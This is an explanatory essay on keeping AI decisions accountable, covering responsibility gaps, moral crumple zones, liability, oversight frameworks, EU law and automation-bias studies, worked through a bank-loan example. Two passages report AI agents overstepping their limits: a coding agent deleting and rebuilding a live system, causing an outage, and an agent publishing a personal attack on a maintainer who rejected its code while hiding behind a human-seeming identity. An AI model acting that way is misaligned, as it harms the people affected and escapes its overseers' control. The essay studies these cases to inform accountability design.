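# Mechanisms for keeping power tied to responsibility when AI makes or shapes decisions

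## How power and responsibility come apart when AI makes decisions

AI accountability concerns who must answer for what AI systems do, and which rules and institutions can hold those responsible to account. Banks, employers, insurers and governments already use these systems to refuse loans, rank job applicants and settle claims, and newer systems carry out long tasks with little human direction. An organisation that adopts them can affect more people with fewer staff, but it does not automatically become accountable for more. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have proposed ways to close this gap, from human approval of each decision to compulsory insurance.

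In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that societies were handing consequential work to computers while losing track of who would answer for the results. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisited that warning and concluded that machine learning had made the problem worse.

### Power, responsibility and accountability

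Power over outcomes is the ability to cause or prevent results that other people have to live with. Someone can hold it by acting directly, giving instructions, or choosing the targets and tools others work with. For example, on a busy afternoon a garage manager tells a new fitter to skip the final check on the wheel bolts, a wheel comes off on the motorway, and the customer breaks a leg.

Several people in this story are "responsible", in different senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four, which Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* explains using his story of a drunken sea captain who lost his ship. Causal responsibility means having contributed to the result. The fitter and the manager both have it, and an object such as a pothole might too. Role responsibility comes with a job. The manager's job includes keeping the safety checks running, even on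 days when she never touches a car. The third sense is capacity, the ability to understand and control one's own conduct, and the fourth is liability.

Moral responsibility, the kind that makes blame appropriate, requires more than causing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share: the person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and acted freely. The manager meets all three. The case against the fitter is weaker, since he was new and had an order from his boss.

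Answerability is the duty to explain and justify what one did, and it may exist without any penalty. The garage's owner can demand an explanation from the manager and then let the matter drop. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty for it. Here it probably falls on the company, even though its owner was on holiday. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for the harm a defective product causes even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

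Accountability is a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Writers on AI commonly adapt this definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens. The forum may be a court, a regulator, a board, a parliament or an electorate. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Payment alone is not accountability either. Cooper and colleagues distinguish the liable party, who compensates the victim, from the accountable party, who comes forward to answer for the harm. A garage that pays the customer a quick settlement to keep quiet has compensated the victim but has not answered for the harm.

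### One lending system and a wrong refusal

In the garage case, anyone can identify the person who had the power, she deserves the blame she gets, and a solvent company pays. Each of these three conditions can fail when an AI system makes the decision. Imagine a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants. The developer, the organisation that builds the model, started with a general model that a large technology company had released, trained it further on repayment records from a data broker, and sold the result to the bank. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. A loan officer confirms each refusal on a screen. When an agency nurse with a perfect repayment history applies, the system marks her as a likely defaulter because she has changed address four times in three years, and she loses the house she was about to buy.

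### Nobody to hold responsible

In one version of the story, the nurse complains and nobody can tell her who went wrong. The broker's records contained many people who had moved after being evicted. The developer picked the model with the best overall accuracy and never checked its accuracy for agency workers. The bank chose a strict cut-off. Each of these choices looks defensible alone, but the harm resulted from all of them together. This is known as the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it would be unfair to single out any one of them.

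The problem of many hands is one of four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum described in 1996. The second is treating bugs as natural hazards of software for which no one is to blame. The third is blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor. The fourth, which she called ownership without liability, is that companies claim strong property rights in their software while using their terms of service to disclaim liability for the harm it causes.

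The excuse that bugs are inevitable is more convincing for machine learning, because some statistical error really is unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a model that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy, whose developers can describe every missed tumour as an expected error. They also point out that a company can switch between calling a mistake an expected error and calling it a bug. If the nurse objects to the bank's refusal, the bank can reply that the system is performing within its stated error rate, and if she doesn't accept that as an explanation for her case, the developer can call the refusal a bug.

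In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the engineers Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner traced the accidents to software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up on accident reports, and found it hard to blame any single person. Many people could have acted differently in that case, but responsibility is harder to assign if everyone took reasonable care and no one could have foreseen or controlled what the system did. The result would be a responsibility gap, in which an AI system causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. Philosophers dispute whether such gaps occur.

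The nurse in this version needs someone who already had a duty to answer for harm when things went wrong, and records that show which organisation did what. Cooper and colleagues see tracing harm through a chain of reused models as a technical challenge that engineers can meet. For harms with many contributors, they favour strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent them, so that the victim no longer bears the loss from bad luck.

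### Blame on the wrong person

Now suppose the bank has detailed records of which loan officer confirmed the refusal of the nurse's loan, and when. The officer had two hundred files to review that day, saw a score but no reasons for it, and had a supervisor who queried every disagreement with the system. The bank dismisses her and announces that it has dealt with the matter.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the people who designed and run it. Her main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct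 indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank that stayed full, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline.

Elish does not absolve the operators, whose actions made the accident worse, but she argues that the story left out the designers of the control room, the managers who had put up with a troublesome filter for weeks, and the regulators who had neglected valve maintenance. Her article draws on a handful of famous accidents, so it doesn't show how often the pattern occurs.

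Better tracing would not have helped the loan officer, because the trace was the evidence against her. The remedy has to ensure that whoever is blamed for a decision had control over it. Either the bank must give her the time, evidence and authority to overrule the system, or whoever set her workload and bought the software must answer for the decisions.

### No consequence for the responsible party

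In the last version, everyone correctly agrees that the lender is at fault. But the lender is a small limited company with £2 million in assets, and the system has wrongly refused thousands of people, costing them a total of £50 million.

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose only what they invested in it. If the company cannot pay its debts, its creditors, including people it has injured, generally cannot pursue the shareholders' houses and savings. This lets people invest in businesses they do not run, but it also means that a company can be judgment-proof, unable to pay the full damages a court could award, and so under-deterred. Suppose a company with £2 million in assets has a one in a hundred chance each year of causing £50 million of harm. The expected harm is £500,000 a year, but the company can lose only its £2 million, so its own expected loss is £20,000. A safety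 check that removes the risk for £100,000 a year would cost society far less than the expected harm, but it would cost the owners more than the loss it saves them. Raising the damages to £100 million would not change the owners' calculation, because the company could still lose only £2 million.

A responsible party can also escape consequences because it is too powerful. The lender might be a bank so large that the government depends on it, or a company that helps write the rules it must follow. Kun compares the users of AI to the English barons of 1215, whose king was powerful and reluctant to answer to anyone. Magna Carta gave the barons a committee of twenty-five that could demand redress and use force if the king refused. Kun thinks neither markets nor laws can yet constrain AI companies in that way. Identifying the responsible party more precisely does little here for the nurse, who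 needs a forum that the lender does not control and compensation from money that it cannot shelter.

### What advanced AI adds

Bureaucracies and companies produced all of these failures long before AI, but AI lets an organisation do more harm for each person it employs to answer for it. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that one more automated decision costs almost nothing, while examining one more disputed decision takes an attentive person with expertise, evidence and the authority to change the result. As an organisation uses more AI, its capacity to act therefore outgrows its capacity to explain and correct its decisions. The essay calls this widening gap the accountability lag.

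The essay proposes asking which accountability mechanisms would grow with the system if its use grew a hundredfold. If the bank refuses 40 people a day and an officer spends 20 minutes on each refusal, the work takes a little over 13 of its two officers' combined 16 working hours. At a hundred times the volume, there are 4,000 refusals a day, and spending 20 minutes on each would take about 167 officers. If the bank keeps only two, they have about 14 seconds for each refusal. The essay cites an even faster case, the American health insurer Cigna, whose claim-review system reportedly let company doctors deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

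The essay reports no measurements of the lag across organisations, and AI may well make some of the checking easier, such as searching thousands of refusals for a suspicious pattern. But someone must still have the authority to reverse the decision and the patience to hear the person it harmed, and these parts of the work do not scale.

Speed is a separate problem from volume. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks and acts on other systems with little human direction, may finish before anyone can object. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. The paper's sources for this account are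 an incident database and a blog. If the account is right, Amazon also required two people to approve such changes but had never extended that rule to changes made by agents, so the mistake was not the engineer's alone.

Agents can also delegate to other agents. The bank's system might ask one agent to verify the nurse's income, and that agent might pass part of the job to another, until no one at the bank can follow the chain. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) warns that such chains can grow faster than anyone's capacity to trace them. The paper examines an incident involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. An OpenClaw agent wrote and published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library, after he rejected code the agent had submitted. The agent had a human-seeming identity across several websites, and its operator remained unidentified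 for more than a week. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw supported the agent.

When software replaces staff, an organization also loses people who could object to its decisions or report them. A bank with fifty loan officers, for example, has fifty people who might notice that every agency nurse is refused a loan, and who might argue with a manager, decline to sign, or call the regulator. Cooper and colleagues similarly observe that when software displaces staff, accountability can disappear with the people who bore it. Some researchers worry that this could happen across whole governments and economies, which they call gradual disempowerment.

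### The sceptical view

Some lawyers and scholars doubt that this problem needs a new name. Three Mile Island and the Therac-25 involved no modern AI, and companies have always been able to shift blame to committees, suppliers and subsidiaries. On this view, "the AI did it" is a bad excuse that courts already know how to reject. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, and awarded the misinformed customer C$812. According to the law firm Baker Botts, a California statute in effect since January 2026 prevents companies from using the defence that the AI system, not the company, caused the harm. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) endorses a Stanford white paper's position that a system's autonomy should not by itself create a responsibility gap.

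At the other extreme, Nguyen and colleagues contend that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible unless the arrangement itself changes. OpenClaw's operator existed all along, for example, and a rule that agents must carry their operator's identity might have produced a name within the hour. The team's own interviews with 27 AI professionals give the sceptics some support. The team coded 24 passages about responsibility being lost between ordinary organisations in a supply chain and only 4 about spawning agents and similar novelties, though they caution that such counts do not measure how common a problem is.

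The sceptics are largely right about the kind of problem this is, and right that the law can assign responsibility for what an AI system does whenever lawmakers and judges choose to. But existing institutions may still not cope. As Medsker and Virmani observe, the Air Canada case went well because it had one identifiable victim, a single clear cause and a competent tribunal. Abolishing a defence does not identify an anonymous operator, give a company with no assets the money to pay, or provide the other 165 loan officers.

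### Which mechanism for which failure

The main proposals for cases where nobody can identify the responsible party are to settle in advance who is responsible. A regulator can require a bank to name an executive who answers for its lending system. Identifiers and logs can connect an AI agent's actions to the person or company behind it. Strict liability would let a person harmed by an AI system recover their loss without proving whose carelessness caused it.

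Preventing misplaced blame calls for rules on human approval that give the reviewer real control over the decision. The loan officer lost her job because she signed off on a decision she didn't control. It also calls for mechanisms that direct questions about a decision to the organization's leaders. One is the duty of oversight, which requires directors and officers to set up systems that report serious risks and to act on warnings.

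When the responsible party is known but faces no consequences, compulsory insurance can cover damages that a company could not otherwise pay, and changes to the company's ownership and control can alter what its leaders stand to lose. Outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections give the body that holds the company to account facts that the company would rather keep to itself. If the company or government is strong enough to ignore that body or choose its members, only mechanisms that limit concentrated power itself remain.

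## What makes accountability work: tests from research on institutions and companies

A bank can name a responsible executive, keep detailed logs and hire auditors without anybody answering for a wrongly refused loan. Political scientists, economists and psychologists have spent decades studying when such arrangements change how powerful people behave. They mostly looked at governments and companies that used no AI, but their findings concern the people and organisations that would still have to answer for decisions made or shaped by AI.

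### Actors and forums

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) proposed a definition of accountability to establish whether European Union institutions really answered to anyone. It describes three stages in which an actor informs a forum, meaning the person or body it answers to, and the forum then questions the actor and judges its conduct. The actor must face the possibility of consequences, but the forum need not impose any, so a regulator that questions a bank hard and then clears it has still held it to account.

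The consequences may come from a different body than the one that investigates. An ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public institutions, often cannot punish anyone but can report to a parliament, which then puts pressure on the minister in charge. Consequences can also be informal, such as having to explain a failure on television.

Several things that companies offer as accountability fall outside this definition. If the nurse's bank publishes its error rates, it is transparent, but nobody has the job of questioning it about them. If it consults customers before buying the system, it lets them participate, but accountability concerns what the bank did afterwards. A regulator that dictates which model the bank may use controls the bank without hearing its reasons. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* also separates accountability as a mechanism from accountability as a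 virtue. Even if the bank's staff are conscientious and care about fairness, the nurse may still have nobody to complain to.

When many people contributed to a decision, Bovens describes four ways the forum can choose whom to call to account. It can treat the whole organisation as one actor, which avoids having to work out who did what. It can call the person at the top, who takes the blame in public and then deals with subordinates internally. It can hold any member responsible for everything the organisation did, though he thinks this mainly suits small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, as disciplinary tribunals do with doctors. He considers individual judgement the fairest, but it requires the most evidence, which in the nurse's case is spread across three companies.

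### Control, prevention of abuse, and learning

*Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) assesses accountability against three purposes, because an arrangement can serve one well and another badly. The first is democratic control. Voters hand power to a parliament, which hands it on to ministers and officials, and each of them has to answer to whoever delegated the power. The second is preventing abuse, for which a state sets up courts and audit offices strong enough to investigate and punish the people who govern. The third is learning, in which accountability gives officials feedback that helps them do their jobs better. The paper sets out nine questions, one for each purpose at each of the three stages of accountability.

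| Purpose | Information | Questioning | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic control | Do elected representatives find out what officials did and what effect it had? | Does the debate concern whether officials followed the representatives' wishes? | Do officials have good reason to follow the representatives' agenda? |
| Prevention of abuse | Can the forum investigate well enough to tell whether officials obeyed the rules? | Does the forum have a reason to ask about violations? | Can the forum credibly punish and deter misconduct? |
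| Learning | Do officials and the people they serve get an accurate and timely picture of performance? | Do they keep discussing it, and does anything come of the discussion? | Is the forum strong enough for officials to prepare for it, and safe enough for them to admit mistakes? |

Preventing abuse and learning are in tension. A data scientist at the bank who notices that the system keeps refusing agency nurses will report it more readily if she doesn't expect to lose her job for it. But a bank that never expects punishment has less reason to employ her to look for such problems. Bovens and colleagues decline to rank the purposes of accountability and recommend judging an arrangement against all of them.

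Researchers applied three tests of accountability to eight boards that oversee Dutch government agencies working at arm's length from their ministries. Formally, the boards stood in for the minister, approved major financial decisions and advised the managers. In practice, they met about once every two months and mostly advised. They talked more about future plans than past performance, and they tended to side with the agency when it quarrelled with its ministry. Managers valued the boards and said they would never neglect them. The boards did well on the test of learning and poorly on the other two. The sample is small and the evidence comes largely from interviews with insiders, but a company that appoints its own AI ethics board could easily end up with a similar board, one that mostly advises managers and tends to take their side.

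Kun applies the learning purpose to AI by arguing that a forum's judgement should lead to changes in the system. On this view, the nurse's bank should correct how its model treats changes of address as well as compensate her.

Democratic control is harder to transfer because voters delegate power to a government, whereas the nurse never delegated anything to the bank. The bank's shareholders did entrust it with their money, and research on corporate governance began with their problem.

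### Owners, managers and outsiders

In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* that ownership of large American companies had separated from control over them. A company had thousands of shareholders, each with too small a stake to make supervising the managers worthwhile. Suppose a shareholder owns 0.01 per cent of a company, and spending £10,000 to investigate its chief executive would raise the company's value by £10 million. The shareholders as a group would gain far more than they spent, but a shareholder who funded the investigation alone would spend £10,000 to gain £1,000. If every shareholder reasons this way, nobody supervises the managers.

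Economists call a person who acts on someone else's behalf an agent, and the person they act for a principal. Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) analyzes the costs that arise because the two have different interests, known as agency costs. These are the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on reassuring the principal, and the loss that remains because the agent still makes some decisions the principal would not have wanted.

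A founder who owns her whole company and spends £100,000 of its money on a private jet bears the full cost. If she sells 90 per cent of the shares and keeps running the company, the same jet costs her £10,000 and the new shareholders £90,000, so she will buy it even if it is worth only £30,000 to her. Investors who expect this will offer less for the shares, which gives her a reason to promise audited accounts before she sells. More monitoring isn't always better. An audit that costs £20,000 and prevents £60,000 of waste is worth paying for, but a second one at the same price that prevents another £5,000 is not.

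This reasoning explains why companies often submit to supervision voluntarily. However, it covers only losses to people who have a bargain with the company. Shareholders can pay less for their shares to account for the risk of bad management, but the nurse got no discount for the risk that the bank would refuse her unfairly. If wrong refusals are cheap for the bank and careful checks are expensive, managers who serve shareholders perfectly may treat her worse than lazy managers would. Bovens's account can cover her because his forum does not have to be a principal, so a court can judge a bank that it did not hire.

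The separation of ownership from control also affects punishment. A fine on the bank takes money from its shareholders, while the manager who skipped the checks may have collected a bonus for cutting costs and moved to another company. A penalty large enough to deter the organisation can therefore do little to deter the person who made the decision.

### How people think when they expect to explain themselves

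Even a forum with the right powers may not improve decisions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments on how people make judgments and choices when they know they will have to justify them. Accountability reduced bias under some conditions, made no difference under others, and sometimes made bias worse. It helped most when people learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they did not know. The audience also needed to be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about any particular result.

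An earlier experiment, *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989), tested an explanation for this pattern. People who know their audience's opinion and have not yet committed to a position can save effort by adopting that opinion. If they do not know what the audience thinks, they have to anticipate objections from several points of view, so they examine the evidence more critically. Once they have committed to a position, they put their effort into defending it.

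This research suggests that the bank's loan officer has little reason to think the case through. Her supervisor queries every disagreement with the system, so she knows which answer he prefers, and confirming the refusal is the easiest way to satisfy him. If the nurse complains a month later, the officer will already have a decision to defend. A reviewer would have more reason to think the case through if she did not know her supervisor's view and had to write down her own assessment before seeing the score. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments did not test loan officers working with AI.

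Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that the ones that do need careful design and an audience people respect. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), written for American intelligence agencies, lists both helpful and harmful effects. Accountability has made people's estimates of probability more realistic and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. It has also made them put more money into failing projects, avoid risk indiscriminately and give weight to irrelevant details.

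Much of this work took place in laboratories. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about advertising copy in which staff from several advertising agencies took part. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasised what would be acceptable to the people they answered to rather than what was most accurate. Professionals who need the goodwill of colleagues and clients have more to lose by telling them an unwelcome truth than experimental subjects who will never see their audience again.

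The forum must also decide whether to judge people by how they made a decision or by how it turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* finds that psychological experiments emphasise the benefits of judging the process but have blind spots. Tetlock and Mellers explain the case for each side. Judging outcomes punishes people for bad luck and tempts them to manipulate the measure. At the food company H. J. Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying for services before receiving them, at a cost to the company as a whole. Judging the process avoids these problems, but it can become a ritual in which staff make a show of rigour for their superiors.

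A bank would face both difficulties. If it judged its loan officers only by whether they followed the procedure, they would concentrate on completing the forms. If it judged them by how many of their borrowers defaulted, they would refuse anyone unusual, because a refused applicant cannot default. The bank would not see that refusing the agency nurse was a mistake. To find such mistakes, it would have to reexamine a sample of refusals or lend to some of the applicants the system rejected.

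### Overload and the avoidance of blame

An organisation that answers to several forums may find that they want different things. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Bovens and colleagues describe accountability overload as a condition with four marks:

- the demands take an extraordinary amount of time and energy;
- many of the criteria contradict each other;
- the standards go far beyond good practice in comparable organisations;
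- the standards encourage people to pursue the measure instead of the goal, or to subvert the system.

University administrators in several countries complained that overlapping assessments took scholars away from teaching and research. Officials have an interest in complaining about scrutiny, but Bovens and colleagues note that independent scholars have reached similar conclusions. Some describe an "accountability trap", in which officials get better at meeting the requirements of the body they answer to without serving the public any better. Bovens and colleagues do not judge how common accountability overload is, and they add that too little accountability has historically been the bigger worry.

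Political scientists have also studied how people under scrutiny avoid blame. R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood sorted the methods into three groups. Officials can manage how a failure looks, hand the risky decision to somebody else, or follow procedures so rigid that nobody appears to have exercised judgement.

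AI is useful for all three. A bank can describe a wrong refusal as a statistical error, buy the system from an outside supplier and instruct its staff to follow the score. Nguyen and colleagues borrow the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for a system built so that no one has to answer for its decisions. One of the AI researchers they interviewed spoke of "accountability washing". Heavier penalties do not necessarily solve the problem, since they also give managers more reason to shift the blame to someone else.

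### Can an arrangement make accountability impossible?

Most writers treat these problems as obstacles that better standards, audits and institutions can remove, but Nguyen and colleagues hold that some arrangements make accountability impossible. They searched a database in March 2026, which returned 472 results, and analysed 15 papers after screening the results and following citations. They then reexamined 27 interviews from their broader project, with 13 technical specialists, 7 legal specialists and 7 specialists who study AI in its social setting.

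From this material they drew nine categories of conditions that defeat accountability:

- responsibility spreads across too many actors, or an actor is too powerful to reach;
- the party at the centre of the claim cannot be sued or punished;
- the rules are unclear, or practitioners do not know about them;
- nobody can explain the system or trace what it did;
- the party blamed has no capacity for moral responsibility;
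- the system works too fast, or changes too much, for its overseers;
- people shift the blame or defer to the machine;
- companies portray AI as inevitable or beyond control;
- commercial pressure pushes accountability aside.

The categories contain 20 conditions, and the team turned each one into a diagnostic question. One is whether a specific person in the organisation is accountable for bad outcomes, and another is whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene. When the team applied the questions to the OpenClaw incident, it found 17 of the 20 conditions.

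The interviews also turned up a problem missing from the 15 papers. In 20 passages, interviewees described people who build or run AI systems unaware of the standards that apply to them. A new standard would do little for these people unless someone also told them about it and helped them follow it.

The argument for impossibility starts from the idea that being accountable is a status, like being a company director. Expertise alone doesn't make someone a director. An institution has to confer the position, and it chooses people it expects can perform the role. Likewise, institutions make actors accountable when those actors can justify their conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. If an arrangement contains no such actor, effort within it cannot make anyone accountable.

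Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions on a continuum by how hard they are to fix. An organisation can fix some with existing measures, such as a clear allocation of duties. Most require a change to the arrangement itself, such as a new liability rule, and people who profit from the current arrangement may resist. The hardest cases are those where every candidate for the role lacks a capacity it requires. Their example is an AI system, which cannot experience punishment or remorse.

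Accountability for AI is still possible in that example, because someone other than the AI system can be held accountable. A computer science professor among the interviewees compared this to suing a dog's owner: "If a dog bites you, you are not going to sue the dog." The team similarly recommends making people liable regardless of fault, or restricting where such systems may operate. Those who think the barriers can be removed are therefore right about nearly all of them, if changing the law counts as removing a barrier.

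The team is right that effort inside a bad arrangement is often wasted. Suppose the bank's contract gives it no right to inspect the model it bought. Its compliance staff could write excellent reports for years without learning why the system refused the nurse. The bank would need a different contract or a law entitling it to the information, and the developer may have good commercial reasons to oppose both.

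The diagnostic works better as a checklist of ways accountability can fail than as a measure of how often each failure occurs. By the team's own reasoning, any current AI system would get a "no" on at least two of the questions (whether it has the characteristics of a natural person and whether it can understand consequences), however well its owner answered for it. One team member coded all the interviews and the others reviewed the codes in discussion, but they did not calculate how often independent coders would agree. The team also acknowledges that OpenClaw's unusual autonomy may partly explain the high count.

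### Six questions for judging a mechanism

The following six questions are drawn from this research, but none of the researchers proposes them as a set. Doing well on one does not make up for failing another. For example, naming a responsible person who had no power over the decision creates a scapegoat, and a thorough investigation achieves little if the company can ignore its findings.

1. **Is the accountable party identifiable?** A forum needs somebody to question. This can be a company rather than an individual, which helps when many people contributed to the harm, but the forum must be able to find it.

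2. **Did that party have the authority, information and time to change the outcome?** The loan officer did not, so the question moves to whoever set her workload. A company can be liable for harm it could not have prevented, but that is a reason to compensate the victim, not to blame an employee.

3. **Does an independent forum get evidence it can check?** The Dutch boards received plenty of information but stood close to the managers they oversaw. A regulator may be fully independent and still depend on the bank's own summary of its error rates. It needs both independence and access to records that it can test for itself.

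4. **Can the forum impose and collect a consequence that outweighs the gain?** The chance of detection matters here as much as the size of the penalty. Suppose checking the system's accuracy for agency workers would cost the bank £300,000 a year, and a regulator has a one in ten chance each year of catching a bank that skips the check. A £1 million fine then has an expected cost of £100,000, so skipping the check pays. The fine would have to exceed £3 million, and the bank would have to have the money. Someone who can change the decision must also feel the loss.

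5. **Does this happen before harm is irreversible?** Accountability looks backwards, although Bovens observes that people who expect a hostile judgement often adjust their conduct in advance. A forum can also demand the explanation early. Parliamentary committees may require ministers to justify their positions before they travel to a European Council meeting, and may make them change course. The nurse could get her loan after a quick appeal, but a judgement two years later will not get her the house. For harm on a scale that no one could repair or pay for, a mechanism that acts only afterwards has to rely entirely on deterrence.

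6. **Does the mechanism avoid scapegoating and box-ticking?** The people under scrutiny will adapt to it. A mechanism that rewards a signature will produce signatures, and one that punishes whoever is nearest to the failure will teach everybody else to stand further away. The forum should therefore ask how the decision was made and who shaped it, check some of the results independently, and leave people enough safety to report their own mistakes.

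## Requiring a human to approve or supervise AI decisions

Lawmakers and companies worried about AI decisions most often propose having a person check them. At the nurse's bank, the system recommends refusing her loan, and a loan officer reads the file, decides whether to overrule the recommendation, and signs. In principle, this gives the nurse a second chance at a correct decision and a named person to question. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes the "human in the loop" as fast becoming the default safeguard in American plans for AI in government. The value of the check depends on how carefully the officer read the file and whether she could have rejected the recommendation, and nobody can tell either from her signature.

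### Approval, monitoring and appeal

Approval before each act means that nothing happens until a person agrees. This suits decisions that are rare and hard to undo, such as letting an AI agent delete a live database. It becomes slow when there are many decisions, because each one has to wait for a person.

Under monitoring, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as a safety driver does in a self-driving car. One person can sometimes watch several systems at once. But she has to notice a fault and react before it causes damage, often after hours without one.

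Review on appeal happens after the decision, when someone who has lost out asks a person to reconsider it. It costs little because most people never ask. The nurse would have to learn that a system had scored her, suspect a mistake and find the time to contest it. The success rate of appeals can also be a poor guide to how often the system is wrong. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and ten appeal, of whom nine win. The success rate is 90 per cent, although only 10 per cent of the refusals were wrong, and 91 of the 100 mistakes still stand.

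### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring and screening job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider, the Act's term for the developer, to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

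Article 14 requires people to approve individual decisions only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities.

Neither article applies yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and those sections contain both articles. The rules will now apply to standalone high-risk systems, such as the bank's, from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards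 committee time to set out how providers can comply. Developers and deployers must already take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

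The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to have somebody click "confirm". EU privacy regulators tried to prevent this in guidance adopted in 2018, which says that a token gesture does not count as human involvement and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

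In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on another way of avoiding the article. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about her score, it described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the agency could deny having made a decision and the lender could not explain a calculation it had not seen.

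The Court did not say how often a lender must depart from a score to avoid drawing strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had noted that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If the nurse's loan officer confirmed 198 of 200 recommendations, that would look bad for the bank, but a high rate of agreement proves little by itself, because an honest reviewer would also agree often with an accurate system. A regulator would need to know how the officer handled the wrong recommendations.

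### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can provide it. Green concluded from the available research that people mostly cannot. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

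Experiments in medicine support his first point. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent. No group read the images without suggestions, so the figures don't measure how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy. They suggest that experience helps, but not enough to make radiologists a reliable safeguard.

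Language models produce a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while the doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors scored 85 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small and used written cases, but its participants had more training in the weaknesses of AI than most loan officers get.

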